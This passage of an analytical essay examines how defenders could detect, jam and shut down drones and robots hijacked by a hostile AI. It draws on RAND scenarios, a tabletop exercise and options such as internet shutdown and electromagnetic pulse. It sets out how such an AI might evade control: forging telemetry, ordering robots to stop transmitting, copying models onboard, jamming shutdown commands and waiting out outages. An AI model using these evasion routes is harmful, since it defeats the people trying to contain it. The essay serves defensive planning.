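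Compliance is hard to measure because a receiver that counts broadcasts misses the drones that break the rule by not broadcasting. A proper count requires comparing the broadcasts received with the drones that radar or a control-signal sensor detects. Even that would miss some offenders, since only radar could detect a drone that sends neither a broadcast nor a control signal.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have suggested going further with robots in general. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, describe a set of example policies meant to limit the damage from hijacked robots. They present these as examples that would need careful work on the trade-offs before anyone adopted them. Several concern what a robot should transmit and receive:

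- A status beacon would announce the robot's location and condition to people, other robots and authorised supervisors nearby.
- Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised control sources.
- Authorised people would have a secure, encrypted channel through which they could direct a robot away from danger, including one that somebody had hijacked.
- Receivers would respond to keep-away signals from places such as oil refineries, and to commands for a safe shutdown.

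Shutting down a robot safely takes more than switching it off, particularly if it is in the air. Vermeer and colleagues give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, then to moving to a safe place to wait for repair. They would also allow software updates only when the robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. That would close one route for hijackers but delay urgent fixes.

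An ordinary drone's link both connects it to its owner and reveals it to the defender. Together these proposals would let the defender cut the owner's connection and still have a beacon to follow and a channel for stopping the machine. In the model, $r$ would be close to zero and $q$ close to $p$, so cutting the connection would nearly always be the better choice. The defender would have to avoid jamming the beacon and shutdown frequencies, much as defenders avoid jamming distress channels now.

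The channels would also create new dangers. Authentication would keep out hijackers, but anyone who stole the keys could stop or steer a great many robots at once. A hijacker could also jam the shutdown command. To prevent this, designers could let a robot move only while it receives a permission signal, so that jamming would bring it to a safe stop. But then a vandal with a cheap jammer could halt every delivery robot in the street, along with any ambulance that depended on the same signal. The choice between the two designs depends on whether it is worse for a particular machine to keep running or to stop when its signal is jammed.

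Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that malicious builders may ignore the rules, and that legitimate firms may follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. Inspectors would also struggle to check so many robots.

One reply is that a missing beacon is itself a warning. If lawful machines announce themselves, a silent machine detected by another sensor deserves a closer look. The strength of the warning depends on how many lawful operators comply. Suppose that in the earlier city, with 10,000 drone flights a year, ten of them attacks, none of the attackers broadcasts and radar detects every flight.

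| Lawful flights that broadcast | Flights with no beacon, per year | Chance that one of them is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 95% | About 510 | 2% |
| 99% | About 110 | 9% |
| 99.9% | About 20 | 50% |

Without beacons to go on, police would put the chance that a given flight is an attack at 0.1%. At 95% compliance, a missing beacon makes an attack 20 times as likely, and police have one or two flights a day to investigate, which seems manageable. At 70%, they have about eight a day, nearly all harmless, so officers would probably stop taking the warnings seriously. The last few percent of compliance are worth more than all the rest, but are presumably the hardest to get, because the people still not complying have forgotten, can't be bothered or object to the rule.

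Attackers can also broadcast a false identity, for example by copying that of a delivery company's drone. A defender can check for this by comparing the broadcast position with radar or direction finding. A drone that copies another's identity but reports its true position would pass that test, so the system also needs signed messages that an outsider can't forge.

Birds are a further problem because they don't carry beacons either. If the radar's filter lets through ten birds a day, as in the earlier example, they add 3,650 unannounced objects a year. Even at 99.9% compliance, they lower the chance that an unannounced object is an attacker from 50% to about 0.3%. A missing beacon is therefore a much better warning where something else can confirm that the object is a machine. A camera at a warehouse gate can do that for a ground robot, and people in the street can probably recognize a humanoid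 robot by sight.

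## When a hostile AI controls the machines

RAND proposed its beacons and shutdown channels for an emergency that hasn't happened, in which someone or something hijacks many robots at once. Most of the evidence about jamming comes from wars in which people built, launched and usually flew the machines. Applying that evidence to a hostile AI means relying partly on scenarios, which show what people worry about, and partly on measurements of what ordinary robots' hardware can do.

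### A port attacked by its own machines

Vermeer and colleagues describe hijacked robots as an insider threat. Owners have already let the machines into their homes, warehouses and ports, so an attacker only has to change the instructions. The attacker could be a state, a criminal group or an AI outside human control. If many robots share a flaw, one malicious update could hijack all of them.

The main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

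This scenario leaves out some difficult steps. Somebody has to obtain and load the explosives, which delivery robots can't do unnoticed in most warehouses. Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate how likely such an attack is. They also note that experts disagree about when, if ever, an AI will be able to do any intellectual task a person can.

All the targets in the example are fixed, so the machines could follow a plan made in advance. Cutting their links after the first tank caught fire would achieve little. Cutting them earlier could stop the plan from reaching the machines, but only if the defender already knew about the hijacking.

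### Four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise on a similar crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

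In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents are acting on their own. The agents have spread through connected machines worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

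Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the US government was poorly equipped to do it. They wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. The government would need network owners to report what the AI was doing and manufacturers, some of them abroad, to help switch machines off. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, presumably because a hijacked robot could ignore a command sent to its software.

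Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise recorded what 50 people thought over a couple of hours and did not test whether the government could shut anything down. The players' pessimism came partly from the script. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far, but RAND had written that spread into the second turn. The complaint about network owners is stronger evidence, because officials know from their own jobs what information they lack.

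Smith and colleagues list tracking and shutdown as parts of one plan, but the two can conflict. If the shutdown works by cutting a network, it also removes the signals that would have been used to track any machine that kept running.

### How much carries over from human wars

Radio works the same way when an AI gives the orders, and machines hunting a moving target would still have to report their findings to each other, as German submarines did. Evidence that depends on human pilots applies poorly to a hostile AI. An AI whose software runs on the machine has little use for a fibre-optic cable, and there may be no single operator to find. Traffic analysis might also reveal less, because copies of the same program could follow a shared plan without a commander.

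A hostile AI may differ from human armies most in how fast it adapts. Armies in Ukraine took about two years to move from the first fibre-optic drones to large-scale use, because they had to buy spools and train crews. An AI could tell every compatible robot to stop transmitting in a single update, possibly before anyone jammed anything. If it did, a defender who had held off jamming to keep the machines detectable would gain nothing.

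The defender has some advantages that armies lack. Manufacturers know how many robots they sold, who bought them and which radios they carry. Because the robots run identical software, a defender who captures one and cuts its link in a shielded room learns what thousands of others will probably do. Civilian robots are also poor at hiding. A delivery robot, for example, works on pavements, and its maker had no reason to make it quiet.

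### Shutting down the internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and quickly against an AI that had spread around the world. One option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

The domain name system translates names, such as a website's address, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers shut down, other computers would rely on stored copies for a while, but most lookups would fail after about a day. People would then lose the internet as they know it, but an AI that kept its own list of numbers could continue to use it.

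Another method targets routing, the system networks use to share information about where to send traffic. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and an AI might find routes through smaller networks.

Crews could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 busy exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some of it, and an AI that only sends short orders needs very little capacity. A slow connection of 1,000 bits a second could deliver a 2-kilobyte plan to a robot in 16 seconds.

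Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Vermeer's analysis is about AI spreading between computers, but robots within radio range of each other could still exchange messages directly, which would at least keep them detectable.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which could destroy a small unprotected chip. The strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 weapons. The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

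The damage would depend heavily on shielding. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength outside. Longer wires collect more energy, so the power grid is especially vulnerable, while a robot off its charger has no long cable attached. A robot in a metal-clad warehouse might therefore survive a pulse that blacked out the city around it. Vermeer makes a similar point about shielded robots and warns that the attack could cripple the equipment people need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

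Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs that would delete the hostile one or compete with it for computing power. Such programs are speculative and would need the internet to spread, so Vermeer suggests releasing them before shutting down the internet, much as a defender might locate drones before jamming them.

The researcher who wrote this paper also contributed to the hijacking scenario and the exercise, so RAND's three publications shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

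### Where the robot does its thinking

The effect of cutting a robot's link depends greatly on where its software runs. If a remote computer decides what the robot does, the robot stops or falls back on simple behavior when the link fails. The defender then loses little by silencing it, because it has usually stopped. A robot with a capable model on board can keep working, and the defender has made it harder to find. In the decision model, $r$, the share of harm that remains after the cut, is near zero for the first robot and could be near 1 for the second.

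Some robot makers run the AI model on the robot, and others run it on remote chips. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, runs its Helix model entirely on the robot. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a remote H100, a data-centre chip. DreamZero, a larger model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, needs two remote GB200 chips to make about seven decisions a second.

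Many robot models have two layers. A slow planning layer decides what to do a few times a second, and a fast action layer turns the plan into movement hundreds of times a second. Only the planning can tolerate a network delay, so Chiam and colleagues expect the biggest developers to put it in data centres and keep a small model on the robot for movement and safety. A robot like that wouldn't collapse when its link failed, but might stop safely or finish the last plan it received, depending on software that a hijacker may have changed.

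The remote computer may be near the robots. Chiam and colleagues tested a data-centre chip serving seven robots with DreamZero and assumed that the chip was on the same site as the robots. A server with eight such chips could run 56 robots in one factory. Shutting down the internet wouldn't affect that factory, but jamming its Wi-Fi would quickly do so, because each decision gives a robot only 1.6 seconds of movement.

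If the robots depend on a server for instructions, a defender can do better by switching off the server than by cutting the link. The robots would have no instructions but their radios would still work, and many would probably keep trying to reconnect. These attempts would reveal their locations, as infected computers in the Kelihos network revealed their addresses when they requested commands. The public network could also stay on. But the defender has to know which server the robots use, and the AI may have several.

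### What fits on board in 2026

Memory, speed and battery power limit the software a machine can run onboard. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measured all three using NVIDIA's Jetson computers for robots. The complete set of models for mapping, planning, moving and handling objects didn't fit on a Jetson Orin with 32 gigabytes of memory. The newer Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes, but it drained batteries up to 160% faster. At that rate, a robot would run for about 38% of its usual time. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports a smaller loss of up to 45% of running time.

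Several models already work without a remote computer, as the top half of the table shows.

| Model | Hardware | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lite VLA | Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer, on a small wheeled robot | Makes one decision about every 11 seconds while simpler software keeps the robot moving |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | On the robot | Controls a factory arm, with 63% success on familiar tasks, and a humanoid |
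| GR00T N1.6 | Jetson Thor | Ran a two-armed robot in a trade-show demonstration |
| Helix | On the robot | Controls Figure's humanoids |
| π0.7 | One remote H100 | Handles objects, with a 5-billion-parameter model |
| DreamZero | Two remote GB200s | Predicts video of what will happen next and derives movements from it |

The first row comes from *Lite VLA* (2025), and the Gemini result comes from The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that the Gemini model can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. NVIDIA says the GR00T demonstration ran without a cloud connection or a script, but gives no success rate.

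Some models run remotely even though they could run on the robot. A model with 5 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits easily on a Thor. Pohland and colleagues ran manipulation models, including π0.7's predecessor π0.5, and found that smaller chips slowed them only modestly, though the delay cut their accuracy by half. If the robot's hardware was good enough, a hijacker could copy such a model onto it so that it no longer depended on a link. The defender therefore needs to know what a robot's hardware can run, as well as where its normal software runs.

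Speed matters less for harm than for useful work. Chiam and colleagues estimate that DreamZero's two chips have about 20 times the computing power of a Thor, so a Thor would need roughly three seconds per decision. A robot would move for 1.6 seconds, freeze for a little over a second and move again, which no factory would accept. Pohland and colleagues gave their robot arms 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box, so part of the lost accuracy may reflect that deadline, which a machine opening a valve in an empty building would not face.

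The hostile AI probably couldn't run on the robot itself. Chiam and colleagues write that the biggest language models have trillions of parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes 500 gigabytes, about four times a Thor's memory. The robot would have to rely on a smaller model, which could still make plans, and on whatever instructions it received before jamming cut it off. NVIDIA reports that a Thor runs the Mistral 3 language models at 52 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 400-word plan would take about ten seconds.

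Chiam and colleagues exaggerate one of the limits when they write that a data-centre chip would drain a humanoid robot's battery in minutes. By their own figures, the battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, the chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts and the moving robot draws a few hundred watts, so the battery would last more than an hour. The chip's liquid cooling is a better reason not to expect robots to carry one soon.

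Onboard hardware is improving. 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026) ("NVIDIA launches new Jetson Thor computers") reports that a module due in early 2027 will be about half the size of the current one and use about half the power, with similar speed on robot models. Other designs split the work between the robot and a remote model. *VLA-ULAP* (2026), for example, combines occasional calls to a remote model with a very small predictor on the robot, to save energy and react faster. Such a robot transmits less than one under constant remote control, and it might keep working for a while after its radio link is cut.

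Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving a robot only the computing power its job requires, because a robot that can't run a large model is less useful to a hostile AI. This limit would make cutting the robot's links more effective. But the commercial trend is toward onboard models, because they let a robot keep working when the Wi-Fi is poor.

### The defender needs the network too

In a war, each side has its own radios, but a hijacked robot in a city uses the same mobile networks and Wi-Fi as everyone else, so a defender who shuts them down loses several ways of finding it. Security cameras can no longer send pictures. Manufacturers stop receiving telemetry, which may include each robot's position and software version. People who see a robot behaving strangely can't call to report it. The microphone networks and passive radars that might find silent machines can also depend on mobile networks.

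Suppose a city has 10,000 robots and an AI has hijacked 500 of them. Telemetry correctly flags 90% of the hijacked robots and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so inspectors have 450 hijacked robots and 475 harmless ones to check. Twenty teams checking 25 robots a day each would finish in two days and miss 50. Without telemetry they would have to check all 10,000, which would take 20 days even if they knew where every robot was. (All of these figures are invented.)

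A capable AI could also forge the telemetry. If only 30% of the hijacked robots looked suspicious, the teams would find 150, miss 350, and finish even sooner. The defender would then lose less by shutting down the network, because the information was already unreliable. Reports from the public are harder to forge in large numbers if people make them in person, but frightened people would report many harmless robots.

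Players in one run of RAND's exercise realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed, and they asked for secure communications in advance. Emergency radios that work without the public network would keep search teams in touch. Broadcast radio could reach everyone else, but robots that aren't transmitting can still receive, so they would also pick up an announcement telling residents which streets the teams will search the next day.

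Mobile operators can block individual subscriptions, so they could cut off robots and leave phones working. They would need a list of robot subscriptions, which they and the manufacturers could prepare beforehand. Blocking a robot's subscription wouldn't disconnect it if it uses its owner's Wi-Fi or connects through a hijacked phone.

The defender also has to turn the network back on eventually, because hospitals, banks, food suppliers and the people repairing the damage need it. If the AI still exists somewhere, any robot that has waited out the shutdown could then reconnect and receive new orders. A soldier who jams drones during an assault doesn't have this problem, because the drones' batteries run out within the hour.

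### Batteries, chargers and spare parts

Whether hijacked robots can wait that long depends on how much power they use while waiting. The table is for a humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. The first two power figures fit Chiam and colleagues' ranges for a moving humanoid and a Jetson Thor, and the last is an assumption.

| What the robot is doing | Power | Time on a full battery |
| --- | --- | --- |
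| Walking and working | 300 watts | Under 7 hours |
| Sitting still with its main computer on | 40 watts | About 2 days |
| Asleep, with only a timer and a simple sensor on | 1 watt | About 12 weeks |

A robot that slept for six weeks would still have half its charge, enough to walk for about three hours. At 4 kilometres an hour, it could reach a target 13 kilometres away. Few civilian robots can sleep that deeply, since their makers expect them to charge overnight. A hijacker can't fix this with a software update because the limit is in the hardware.

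Robots can also recharge. A two-kilowatt-hour charge is small compared with the 30 or so kilowatt-hours an American home uses in a day, so it would be hard to spot from electricity meter readings. But a robot has to reach a socket or charging station, and there are far fewer of those than places to hide. Guarding chargers may be a better way to catch active robots than searching the streets. Cutting the power would make the remaining chargers easier to guard, but it would seriously harm everyone else who relies on electricity.

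Parts wear out more slowly than batteries run down. If one robot in ten broke each month and nobody repaired any, 10,000 robots would fall to about 2,800 after a year and 800 after two. Robots with good hands might take parts from broken ones, but they would eventually run short of whichever part fails most often. In the exercise's second turn, the AI begins taking over factories, which could supply new parts. Factories need deliveries and a lot of electricity, so they are much easier to find and disconnect than a robot in a shed.

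In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal itself, control of key physical systems, enough persuasion to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Robots that depend on people for power and repair would not meet the last requirement. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked.

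That reply is reasonable only if the AI already controls power stations and factories. If its robots are sitting in a shed with half-charged batteries, fewer of them will be able to act each week. Delay therefore helps a defender who can keep the AI away from industry. Otherwise it would help the AI, which could repair its machines while people lost theirs.

### Clearing what remains

Even if nearly all the robots run down, a few could slow the recovery. Suppose repair crews face a 1% chance of meeting a dangerous robot each time they visit a damaged substation. Over 200 visits, the chance of at least one such meeting is

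$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

Crews would want escorts, and work at every site would take longer. Vermeer and colleagues add that trained people might be scarce by then if robots had taken over much of the repair work. The defender might have to choose between switching suspect robots back on and leaving the power off.

Mine clearance is the closest real precedent for searching for dangerous machines after a war. A few hidden weapons can keep people off a large area because nobody knows which parts are safe until someone has checked. A handful of robots missing in a warehouse district would probably have the same effect.

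The speed and cost of clearing mines are poor guides to those of clearing robots. Deminers search soil for small objects, often a square metre at a time, whereas a humanoid robot is the size of a person and can't hide under a few centimetres of earth. A robot also needs power to stay dangerous, while a mine can stay dangerous for decades without it. But mines don't move, so ground that deminers have properly cleared stays clear, whereas a robot can walk into a building that a team searched the day before.

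To see how much movement matters, suppose teams search a tenth of a district each day and never miss anything in the part they search. With 200 mines, they find 20 a day and finish in ten days. With 200 robots that move about at random, the number left after $t$ days is about

$$200\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

| Days of searching | Mines left | Moving robots left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 121 |
| 10 | 0 | 74 |
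| 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 46 | 0 | 2 |

Robots that avoided the teams would last longer, but moving uses power. A humanoid drawing 300 watts would stop within a day if it couldn't recharge. So a cut-off robot can keep moving and run down, or stay still until a methodical search finds it. Locking the doors of searched buildings would make it harder for a robot to get back in.

Manufacturers' records could help most at the end of the search. If a company sold 10,000 robots in the region and teams have accounted for 9,940, then 60 are missing, and teams can use their serial numbers to find out who owned them and where to start looking. Deminers often have no such reliable count of the mines in a field. The records wouldn't include robots built in a hijacked factory, though, so teams would also have to check what each factory produced before its power went off.
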